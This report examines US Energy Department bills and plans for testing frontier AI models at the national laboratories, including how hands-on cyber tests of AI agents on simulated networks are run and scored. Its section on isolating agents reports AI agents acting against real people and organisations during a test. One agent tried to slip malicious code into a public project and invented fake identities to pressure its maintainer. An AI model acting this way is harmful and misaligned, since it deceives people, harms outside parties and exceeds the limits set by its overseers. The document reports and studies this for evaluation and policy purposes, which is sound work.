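# US Department of Energy proposals to test frontier AI models at the national laboratories

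## What the laboratories are and what a hands-on cyber test of an AI model requires

The United States Department of Energy is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and energy policy, and it funds much of American research in the physical sciences. Much of this work happens at its 17 national laboratories. They employ over 50,000 people and run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, including Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*. From 2023 on, a department plan, several bills in Congress and several presidential directives proposed using the laboratories to develop or test frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. One purpose of such testing is to find out how well a model can hack.

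Each laboratory answers to one of the department's program offices. The Office of Science oversees ten of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. Three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. The other four come under offices for particular fields. Idaho National Laboratory, for instance, belongs to the nuclear energy office.

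Outside organisations operate all but one of the laboratories under management and operating contracts. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the army wanted scientists and engineers it could not easily hire directly. According to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research goals and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles the day-to-day work. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2025) lists a Honeywell subsidiary as the contractor for Sandia, and a company whose members include Bechtel and the University of California as the contractor for Livermore. Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, has a part in seven of the 16 contracts.

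Under this arrangement, some office has to turn an order to the Secretary of Energy into a funded task for a contractor before AI models can be tested. Most of the people who do the testing are employed by a university, a nonprofit or a company.

The laboratories were thinking hard about AI before any of the proposals, but mostly about how to use it. In 2022, over 1,000 people from laboratories, universities and technology firms met in a series of workshops. The resulting Department of Energy report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, is almost entirely about AI as a research tool. Its chapters cover fast approximations of slow simulations, robots that run experiments, new materials and the computers required for this work.

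### Three things called a testbed

The proposals promise "testbeds", and people use the word for three quite different things.

At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, a testbed is a place to try new computer chips, and an AI model is just a workload to run on them. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI Testbed* offers specialised AI machines from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova, and scientists apply for time on most of them with a project proposal. According to slides by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025), the aim is to learn how well scientific programs run on these chips and how to combine the chips with supercomputers.

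A testbed can also be a platform for evaluating models, made up of computers, software and a fixed set of tasks that testers give to each model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes them as self-contained puzzles in skills such as breaking into a web application or working out what a compiled program does.

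A cyber range is an isolated network of target machines on which testers can stage, score and repeat attacks. Many ranges are older than AI agents and exist to train human defenders.

The Energy Department's own wording does little to distinguish these. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a single line on testbeds for "new AI tools, hardware, and algorithms". The same page lists adversarial testing of models, including for cyber threats to the power grid, and assessment of models' scientific abilities as separate items.

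The meaning of "AI testbeds" in a law matters because a programme delivers what the law funds. If the law doesn't define the term, the department could comply by spending all the money on new chips and still not know whether any model can break into an electric utility. An evaluation platform would come closer, but without a network to attack, it measures skills one at a time. A range has the network, but it can't be used for this purpose until someone supplies a model and the software to connect the model to the network.

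### How the test works

In a hands-on cyber test, an AI agent acts against working computers instead of answering questions about them. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. Two of the most detailed public accounts of such tests come from outside the American laboratories, one from the British institute and the other from a group at Fudan University in Shanghai (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *AgentCyberRange*). The Fudan group built eight company-like ranges with 156 machines, and the software to run agents on them.

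It starts with access to the model. Developers ship their models with filters and training that block hacking requests, so a test of the public version measures what an ordinary user can get out of it, which may be far less than the model can do. Liu and colleagues used models as they came, and in 12 trials Claude Opus 4.7 refused to go on for safety reasons. They had to leave those trials out of the results. The British institute has an arrangement under which it can switch the developers' filters off, but this rests on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. (By December it had published results for two OpenAI models all the same.)

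Next the testers give the model its tools. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same attacking machine, stocked with the standard programs professional penetration testers use and short instructions for them. A software layer translated the same task and budget for each agent, so that differences in score would come from the agents.

Isolating an AI agent during a cyber test is difficult. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute ran a range challenge 122 times in July 2026 with internet access deliberately left on, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. No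 agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates it from the institute's other systems. The agents acted through the open internet connection. General security monitoring, which had not been built to watch the test as it ran, raised the alarm. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), also from the institute, reports that by October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work. A laboratory that connected an agent to real industrial controllers would have less margin for such a mistake.

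The testers also have to set a goal and decide how much to tell the agent, which changes the score a lot. In AgentCyberRange, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through an internal network when given only the address of one machine. It solved 46.3% when given a map of the network and a list of its weaknesses. A badly set goal can cause problems more serious than a distorted score. In some of the runs behind the British incident, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

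During the run, the agent works alone until it finishes, gives up or reaches a set limit. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours for each internal network. The British institute allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Scores were still rising at that limit, so a failure shows only that the agent did not succeed within it.

Scoring must use evidence from the target machines, because an agent's own report of success may be wrong. In AgentCyberRange, the agent must leave a marker file on each machine it takes over, and for some tasks it must put the file where only an administrator can write. The software then checks for the files.

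After each run, the testers restore every machine to its starting state and begin again, because a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable server with a ready-made tool and failed; in another, it wrote its own attack program and broke in. Its score of 31.7% is an average over three attempts, and it rises to 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of the three succeeded.

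The last step is to compare the model with people, which is currently the weakest part of the method. The British institute estimates that its best-known range, a 32-step attack on a company network called The Last Ones, would take human experts 20 hours. For its smaller puzzles, it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, the level the best models have now reached.

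How well a score predicts performance on real networks depends on the test network. The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, with no security team to respond and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute has since built a harder one, Zero Energy, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes as a hardened company network with no planted attack path. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no defenders were watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even with those caveats, another simulated office network would probably add little to what testers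 already have, while live defenders and real industrial equipment would add more.

### Average progress and full completion

Testers report both the average number of steps completed and the rate of full completion because one model can do better than another on the first measure and worse on the second. In a made-up example, two models each make ten attempts at a 20-step intrusion, which runs from finding the first way in to controlling the whole network. Model A completes all 20 steps in three runs and only 6 in each of the other seven, so its average is (3 × 20 + 7 × 6) / 10 = 10.2 steps and its rate of full completion is 30%. Model B completes 15 steps in every run, so its average is 15 and its rate of full completion is zero.

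A is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can try again. With a 30% chance each time, the chance of at least one complete success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But B always stops at the same place, which suggests that it lacks a single skill, and a better tool or the next version of the model might let it succeed every time. B's ten failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that succeeds one time in four would still fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

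*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs it finished.

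Stage-by-stage scores also help explain why a model failed. The AI Security Institute has a second range, Cooling Tower, built around operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power grids and water plants. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result was almost no evidence of its skill with industrial controls. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

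### What a laboratory would need

Taken together, the steps amount to a list of seven needs:

- access to the model, by the developer's consent or by legal compulsion, and preferably with its filters off
- realistic targets, which by now means defended networks or real industrial equipment
- containment, with control over every outside connection and monitoring during the run
- skilled staff (six senior security experts worked on AgentCyberRange), with security clearances wherever the targets or the results are secret
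- computing power for the model and for the simulated machines
- money for all this, year after year, because models outgrow a range within months
- legal authority to do the work, and permission from the owner of every machine that the agent can reach

Computing power, which the laboratories are best known for, may be the least scarce thing a hands-on cyber test requires. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. The cost changes if a model has to run inside a classified facility, because the laboratory must then host it on its own machines.

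Money and legal authority come from Congress, normally in two separate laws. An authorization creates a programme or permits an agency to run it, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation provides the money. If Congress authorizes $100 million a year for model testing but never appropriates it, the programme exists in law but has no money to run tests. A presidential directive provides neither money nor legal authority. The president can only tell the department how to use the powers and funds it already has, so such orders usually say they are "subject to the availability of appropriations".

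The national laboratories can already test a willing developer's model without a new law, if someone funds the work. The department has broad powers to do research, and its laboratories can also take on work that another agency or a company pays for. However, a general requirement for developers to hand over their models would normally take a statute.

The main proposals and trials, in order of date:

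- October 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tells the Energy Department to plan AI testbeds and tools for evaluating models.
- October 2023: Senators introduce the TEST AI Act, for a testbed shared with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- July 2024: The department announces FASST, its plan for AI in science and security, and senators introduce the Department of Energy AI Act to authorize it.
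- October 2024: A presidential memorandum on national security calls for classified testing of AI models, with the nuclear part going to the Energy Department.
- September 2025: Senators introduce a bill for compulsory testing of advanced AI at the Energy Department.
- November 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, which builds on the laboratories' supercomputers and data.
- January 2026: Anthropic and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe a trial of Claude on a simulated water plant.
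- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 sets out how the government is to deal with models of high hacking ability.

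## The 2024 FASST plan and the Department of Energy AI Act

In 2024 the Energy Department proposed a programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. The 17 laboratories would prepare their scientific data for training AI, buy new supercomputers and build their own models. Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced a bill to authorize the programme, initially at $2.4 billion a year. Congress never passed it, and FASST ended with the Biden administration. Most of the plan concerned building AI, and only a small part concerned evaluating AI systems for danger. The bill did not specify how the laboratories would obtain a company's model or what they would test it on.

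### From the workshops to the roadmap

People at the laboratories were arguing for a large AI programme before ChatGPT existed. An advisory committee to the department's Office of Science recommended one in 2020, according to *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (Stevens, 2024), a set of slides that makes the case for FASST. Rick Stevens, of Argonne and the University of Chicago, says more than 1,300 researchers were consulted over the years. By the 2022 workshops, the organisers had noticed that AI research was moving towards a few large models that can each do many tasks. They made these "foundation models" one of six themes, and the models later became the centre of the FASST plan.

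Both bills discussed below would have ordered the Secretary of Energy to write a strategic plan consistent with the Department of Energy report that came out of those workshops in 2023.

David Turk, the deputy secretary, announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at a technology fair in Washington. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) quotes Turk asking the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT, except that "it speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who ran the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that the money would go to problems that companies can't or won't invest in. As a proof of concept, the department pointed to a battery material it had designed with Microsoft that uses 70% less lithium. The president's budget request for the coming year included $455 million for this kind of work.

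Stevens was more combative in slides from the same month, complaining that the US government had concentrated on "mitigating AI risks rather than exploiting advantage" and had spent too little on AI for purposes that are neither commercial nor military. So at least one of the plan's advocates saw it partly as a corrective to Washington's interest in AI safety, which may help explain why so little of it dealt with testing.

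A roadmap followed on 16 July. In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Department of Energy promised to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with partners from universities and industry.

### Four pillars

The department's handout on FASST set out four pillars, which Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, summarises in a sceptical set of notes. Stevens's slides attach yearly targets to them, which give an idea of the scale that the laboratories had in mind:

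- Data: the laboratories would clean and organise their classified and unclassified scientific data so that models could learn from it. Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens over five years, about 67 times what the slides estimate for GPT-4's training.
- Computing: the department would buy new supercomputers designed for AI. The target for fiscal 2030 was 1,000 "AI exaflops", where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.
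- Models: the laboratories would train three foundation models for particular sciences in fiscal 2026 and 12 a year by 2030.
- Applications: staff would adapt these models to the department's own problems, with 10 applications in 2026 and 60 in 2030.

By Lockwood's account, the work under the third pillar was the development of the department's own frontier models for science, and these were the models that had to be safe. The pillar's name in the handout, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI models and systems", could be mistaken for that of a testing programme.

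Stevens's yearly deliverables don't include testing any company's model. The main slides mention "great risks, especially in global security" and a goal of anticipating and reducing them, but only in general terms. The backup slides list ten dangers, the last of them "accelerated cyberwarfare". The slides discuss evaluation more, but mostly to find out how much science a model knows and whether its results are reproducible. Argonne was already organising a language model project, AuroraGPT, and one of the project's eight working groups dealt with evaluation, including safety.

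The handout listed AI governance among five intended outcomes, after defence models, recruitment, scientific discovery and clean energy. Stevens argued in his slides that a government that wants to regulate AI needs experts who do not depend on the industry, and that "DOE can be a trusted neutral party to provide this expertise". The department gave governance one sentence in its July announcement, promising "insight into properties of AI systems at scale". Lockwood found several of the other promises vague and thought governance was the most compelling part of the pitch.

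People who have trained large models are likely to be better at testing someone else's. But training its own models first would have been a slow and indirect route to testing, because the department would have had to hire the staff and buy the machines. It was already examining companies' models more directly. Fu told senators in September 2024 that the NNSA had been evaluating both open and proprietary models "for some time now", according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). That work had begun before Executive Order 14110 and did not depend on FASST.

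### S. 4664 as introduced

Manchin, who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664) on 10 July 2024. The bill would have given the Secretary of Energy 180 days to set up FASST as a central AI programme, with the department's four pillars as its components.

The Department of Energy AI Act defines a testbed as "any platform, facility, or environment that enables the testing and evaluation" of theories and technologies. It gives hardware, software and field environments as examples of places to test, and AI models and devices as examples of things to test. A room of new chips, an evaluation platform for models and a cyber range would each qualify, so the department could have chosen which of them to fund.

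The bill defines "frontier AI" as "the leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this wording excludes every existing model, but a second clause adds any AI model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). GPT-4 would probably have counted, since Stevens's slides put it at about 1.8 trillion. But developers often keep the figure secret, and a smaller model can outperform a larger one, so a tester could not have relied on this threshold to identify the most dangerous models.

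One condition in the bill's definition of a "foundation model" is that the model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The bill also orders the Secretary to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. Read literally, it would have required the department to build models with dangerous abilities. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this as a goal, but the wording implies that they saw the department as a future developer of risky AI as well as a judge of it.

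Two provisions of the bill mention testbeds. Under the first, the Secretary was to develop "early-stage AI testbeds" for new software, hardware, algorithms and applications. This provision is in the part of the bill on computing platforms, next to clauses on energy-efficient hardware and the purchase of supercomputers, so it probably means something closer to Argonne's collection of experimental chips than to a network that an AI agent can attack. The second, in a later list of shared resources, covers testbeds for "the intersection of AI and cyberphysical systems", meaning systems in which computers control physical equipment. These are closer to an industrial test network, but their stated purpose is to speed up progress in the field, and the provision does not mention attacks.

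The largest new institutions would have been at least eight AI research and development centres, each at a national laboratory chosen by competition. Each centre would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, with a possible five-year renewal. The department would also have hired and trained at least 500 new researchers.

The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for the whole programme, which is the source of the $12 billion figure for FASST. Utility Dive, a trade publication, called the annual sum an "appropriation", but the bill only authorized it. The eight centres would have received at least $240 million a year, and another 10% of the annual total, also $240 million, had to go to education and training. The bill did not specify how to divide the remaining $1.9 billion or so, and it guaranteed no share to testing.

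### The risk programme

The "AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program" is the part of S. 4664 that comes closest to testing frontier models. Under it, the Secretary of Energy was to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the secretaries of defence, homeland security and commerce and the heads of the intelligence community and the National Security Agency.

This broad mandate includes one concrete task, creating a taxonomy of risks relevant to the department's missions. The bill required the taxonomy to include seven AI abilities. One is helping to generate "malware and other cyber and adversarial threats", with attacks on critical infrastructure as the example. Others include generating classified or nuclear weapons information, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against human intentions.

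A taxonomy is a reasonable place to begin because testers need to know what they are looking for, but the department could have finished one without running any models. The bill does not require testing a given model before its release, set a deadline for the first evaluation, or specify a score above which anyone would have to act. The Secretary could have justified hands-on cyber tests under the general mandate but would not have had to conduct them.

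Senator Manchin described the bill more generously at the September hearing, telling colleagues that it would "verify the safety of new large language models". Apart from the risk programme, the closest provision in the text is a requirement to develop capabilities for the safe use of AI, so that open scientific models "are released responsibly" and classified models stay secure. Private companies could have used the resulting tools, but the bill did not require anyone to verify a commercial model with them.

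### What the committee changed

The energy committee advanced the bill on 19 November 2024, according to *Department of Energy AI Act*, a page from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Two days later Manchin reported it to the full Senate with a complete replacement text. The U.S. Senate's copy of the replacement lists its proposers as Manchin and Murkowski, who also sponsored the bill.

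The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as reported from committee, no longer includes the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million for each centre or the 10% share for training. It keeps the eight centres and the 500 researchers but authorizes no money for them. Its only authorization is for a new, unrelated section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. The committee filed no written report, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*, and so gave no official reason for the cut. It may have removed the figures because bills without a stated cost are easier to pass at the end of a session. Congress could still have funded the programme, since an authorization needn't name an amount, but supporters would no longer have had an authorized figure to cite when asking appropriators for money.

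The $12 billion figure was therefore also out of date within months. The summary in the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still gives $2.4 billion a year, which is correct only for the bill as introduced.

The sponsors expanded the wording on cybersecurity even as the funding shrank. They added "cyber threats" to the dangers that the department's defensive AI should address, and cybersecurity to its research topics. The malware item in the risk list now covered "tactics, techniques, and procedures", a phrase security professionals use for how an attacker behaves during an intrusion. That is a better description of what a hands-on cyber test measures than "threats" was. The sponsors also added two risks to the original seven: that attackers might compromise an AI system's data, and any emerging or unforeseen risk that the Secretary identified. The first would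 have required a different kind of test because it concerns attacks on AI.

The sponsors changed "early-stage AI testbeds" to "early-stage and application-stage AI testbeds". An application-stage testbed could plausibly be used to try an AI tool on working grid equipment, though the bill gives no example. The sponsors also required at least one of the eight centres to focus on applied energy. Both changes would have made room for the laboratories that work on power systems. The taxonomy was still the risk programme's only definite product.

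### The House bill

Representatives Brandon Williams of New York and Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon introduced a smaller bill on 18 September 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), H.R. 9671, doesn't mention FASST. It would have rewritten a provision of the fiscal 2021 defence act under which the department already had an AI research programme. The bill set funding at $300 million a year for six years, $1.8 billion in all.

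Its definition of a testbed was almost the same as the senators', but it was much more specific about the purpose. It required the department to set up at least one data-centre testbed for hardware and algorithms that use less energy, which a laboratory could have done without learning anything about a model's hacking ability.

The House bill called for a taxonomy of AI risks but listed none, so it did not mention malware. In other respects it was better suited to testing. Its research topics included verification, validation and control of AI systems. It named the department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), which protects energy networks from attack, among the offices required to take part. It would also have let the Secretary accept money from other agencies and private companies for joint projects, within limits set by appropriations.

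| | S. 4664, July 2024 | H.R. 9671, September 2024 | S. 4664, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years | no sum |
| New centres | at least eight, with $30 million a year or more each | at least two institutes | at least eight, no sum |
| Main testbeds | early-stage, for AI software, hardware and algorithms | a data centre for energy-efficient AI | early-stage and application-stage |
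| Cyber abilities in the risk list | malware and other cyber threats | no list | malware and attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures |
| Companies' duty to provide models | none | none | none |
| Cyber range | none named | none named | none named |

Neither version of S. 4664 gave the department a right to access a company's model. Both directed the Secretary to "seek to establish partnerships" with companies and nonprofits, and to protect any information they chose to share. A developer could have refused access, or offered only the public version with its filters on. The House bill has the same arrangement. All three texts would have allowed a cyber range, but none specifically provided for one.

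S. 4664 would have supplied the resources for a hands-on cyber test that the laboratories already had most of. It offered computing power and researchers, and in July it also offered a great deal of money. It did not address access to models, realistic targets or containment, which such a test also needs. Its cybersecurity clause protects the department's data and does not cover keeping an AI agent inside a test network.

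### The case for the plan and the doubts about it

Supporters relied heavily on competition with China to make their case. At the September hearing, Manchin displayed a chart of shares of high-quality AI research papers, with China at 37% and the United States at 13%, as proof of how far behind America was. But research papers are a poor guide to who has the best models. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology-policy specialist who testified at the same hearing in favour of a bigger role for the laboratories, said that American developers of frontier models were "undisputedly in the lead". In his slides, Stevens also described the country as the leader in commercial AI. The chart therefore did little to support a new government programme, unless commercial AI leaves important needs unmet.

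Manchin argued that private investment can't replace public research in nuclear security, genomics and advanced manufacturing, because these fields have no established commercial market for AI. Fu argued that an AI system that helps run the power grid should learn from scientific data of known origin, rather than the internet text that commercial language models learned from, because a mistake can cause a blackout. Fu's is a good argument for building specialised models, but it has almost no bearing on whether the laboratories should test ChatGPT's successors, since a commercial model's hacking ability is a risk to the grid whatever the department builds.

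Supporters also argued that it would be economical to use supercomputers and staff the country had already paid for. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter of support. The bill would have had the department buy computer hardware, which all five companies make or design. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the department's research budget, also backed the bill. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at DOE* (2024) called the department's role in AI policy "vastly understudied" and looked for ways to keep it involved. Kaushik told Axios in July that the bill might at least get the laboratories "talking to each other".

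Even Manchin, the bill's sponsor, worried about duplication. He asked the witnesses whether Congress had given the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, money to recreate what the laboratories already did. Fu answered that the two were complementary because the NSF trains people and gives grants, while the department takes on problems that need large teams and large machines. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Kaushik agreed. Manchin seemed unconvinced that they were speaking freely and ended by assuring them that they need not feel "muffled". Nobody from the NSF testified. The House bill added a duty to avoid unnecessary duplication with the NSF.

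On testing, the Energy Department's role overlapped more awkwardly with that of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to evaluate models. Senator John Hickenlooper asked how the two departments worked together. Fu replied that they were still negotiating an agreement, under which the Energy Department would contribute what the NNSA had learned from its own evaluations. S. 4664 would have required only that the Secretary of Energy consult the Secretary of Commerce. It didn't specify who would test what, and two agencies asking the same developer for voluntary access might well have interfered with each other.

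Cost was the most obvious problem with building government models. Kaushik, who admired the plan, told Axios that $455 million was "a starting point" and that the job would arguably take tens of billions of dollars over five years. Even the $12 billion in the bill was low compared with that estimate. Stevens thought the programme needed 2,000 more staff. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, repeated that figure in its comments to the department.

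Stevens's slides suggest that this might not have been enough. They list 327 people who worked on Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. At ten models a year, the 2,000 new staff would have averaged 200 per model even if they had only trained models, and the plan also required them to prepare the data and build the applications. The comparison is rough, because a model for materials chemistry may need a smaller team than a general chatbot. But recruiting was already hard. Fu and Gleason told the committee that the laboratories lose people to companies, which Fu said pay considerably more.

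The plan also raised security concerns. Kaushik warned that putting all the government's classified models in one department could create "a single point of attack" for foreign spies. Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, cited a report that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals at Los Alamos since 1987, and accused the department of not taking the threat seriously. The November text added a section on foreign visitors that addresses the same concern. Espionage is also a serious concern for model testing, because a laboratory holding a developer's unreleased model with the filters off would be a valuable target.

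### How the plan stalled

FASST needed money more urgently than a new law, since the department already had an AI research programme in law. Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee unanimously approved a bill on 1 August 2024 with a new $100 million line for AI and machine learning. The committee also endorsed FASST and recommended at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science. Even if the two amounts did not overlap, they came to $260 million, a little over half of the $455 million request. For the Office of Science as a whole, House appropriators proposed $8.39 billion, compared with $8.60 billion in the Senate.

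The House and Senate never agreed on an energy and water bill. The House broke off its debate in July 2024, and in March 2025 Congress gave up on separate spending bills for the year and passed a law that kept most accounts at their 2024 amounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (Holt and Normand, 2025). Without a final bill, the Senate committee's recommendations, including the new AI line, had no force. The department could still pay for AI research out of its ordinary budget, as it had for years, but it had no new money for a programme on the scale of FASST.

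Meanwhile, FASST had not officially begun. September slides by the Department of Energy (2024) describe it as "a proposed initiative". The department asked the public for ideas until 11 November, after the presidential election. Lockwood looked for a schedule that month and found none, because the plan "is not funded".

The bill also ran out of time. Axios had guessed in July that it might pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. The committee reported it on 21 November, which left about six weeks. It went onto the Senate calendar as number 631 but never got a vote. When the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, all its unfinished bills died, including this one and the House bill, H.R. 9671. Manchin, the committee chairman who had pushed the plan, had not run for re-election and left the Senate that day. Williams, the House bill's lead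 sponsor, had lost the November election. Murkowski was still in the Senate and could have tried again.

The change of administration ended FASST. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day and appointed new leaders at the department. The new leaders could drop FASST without asking Congress because it was based on an announcement and a roadmap. Lockwood's notes now carry a warning that they are historic and that the Genesis Mission has replaced FASST.

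The missing money probably mattered most, though it is hard to say which of these failures was decisive. If S. 4664 had passed in its November form, FASST would have had a firmer legal basis but still no budget, in a year when Congress was holding most spending flat. The new administration would also have found it harder to abandon a programme with staff and contracts, although it could have renamed the programme.

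Part of the House proposal may have survived in a bill introduced after the session ended. In April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8516* (2026), a long AI bill. The U.S. Congress contents list for the bill includes a "Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program", the same name Williams and Bonamici had used.

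## The TEST AI Act and a testbed shared with the standards institute

Eight months before the Department of Energy AI Act, another group of senators introduced a much shorter bill devoted entirely to testing. The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act, or TEST AI Act, would have paired the Energy Department with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced it on 30 October 2023, rewrote it in 2024 and introduced a third version in 2025. Congress has passed none of them, and the latest version would reveal the least about how well a frontier model can hack.

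### Three texts

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024) contains both the original bill, S. 3162, and the committee's replacement for it. Under the original, NIST would have led the work, in coordination with the Secretary of Energy. It would have set up testbeds to develop guardrails for AI, examine how people might misuse it, and find out what makes systems fail or leaves them open to attack. A memorandum between the two departments would have given NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff and facilities. This access would have supported, among other things, a classified testbed "as necessary", yearly assessments of the risk of misuse, and federal oversight of AI, including its commercial uses. The bill singled out weapons of mass destruction but did not limit the work to them, so it could easily have covered a hands-on cyber test of a company's model. It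 set no deadline and no end date.

Luján and John Thune of South Dakota then replaced the bill's whole text. Their version made the Energy Department and NIST equal partners in a pilot programme, starting within a year of enactment, to find out whether such testbeds were feasible and advisable. The two agencies had to set up at least one testbed, and the programme would have ended seven years after enactment. The replacement would also have deleted from the law that governs NIST a permanent clause on testbeds that the original bill had set out to strengthen.

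The 2024 text kept the classified testbed but no longer covered misuse, yearly risk assessments or the oversight of commercial AI. It focused mainly on AI systems that federal agencies use or are considering. The testbeds were for "red-teaming", defined as structured adversarial testing of an AI system, and "blue-teaming", which means checking a system's security and suggesting repairs for an organisation that needs an independent review. The AI system is usually the target in this kind of work, unlike in a hands-on cyber test, where the model does the attacking. A red team might, for example, try to trick an agency's chatbot into revealing private records.

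A more ambiguous clause called for the testing of "artificial intelligence systems to identify, evaluate, and mitigate" cyber vulnerabilities that threaten critical infrastructure or national security. This could mean looking for vulnerabilities in an AI system, or testing an AI system that looks for them in other software. NIST and the Energy Department could have used the ambiguity to justify measuring hacking ability, but nothing required them to.

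The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, S. 1633, would put NIST back in charge. The Energy Department would still take part, but NIST would get only as much access to the department's facilities as the Secretary of Energy considers necessary. The bill does not mention red-teaming, misuse or classified testbeds. It calls the programme a pilot but sets no end date. A working group of at most ten people from government, industry and universities would write a strategy for NIST to follow.

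The deadlines could leave little time to build the testbeds. The two departments would have 180 days to sign their memorandum, Commerce would have another 90 days to set up the working group, and the group would have a year to write the strategy, for a total of 635 days. NIST must have testbeds that follow the strategy within two years of enactment, so if everyone took the time allowed, about 95 days would remain to build them. None of the three texts authorizes any money for the work.

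### Measurement standards for the government's own AI

The main limit of S. 1633 is its purpose, which is to develop "measurement standards", or agreed ways of measuring, for AI systems used by federal agencies. To report that an agency's chatbot leaks confidential data in 2% of conversations, for example, testers must first agree on which conversations to try, what counts as a leak and how many attempts they need. Under the bill, NIST would develop such methods, demonstrate them on testbeds and have outsiders review the results. The bill does not require tests of any particular model or set consequences for a model that does badly.

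Such methods are needed. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the 2024 text, points out that red-teaming has no consistent standard. One company may give a varied group of experts unlimited time and full access to a model, while another holds a single short round through the public interface, and both call it red-teaming. Cyber tests have the same problem, because their scores depend heavily on how much the testers tell the agent. A standard would have to specify how much to tell it before two laboratories could compare their results.

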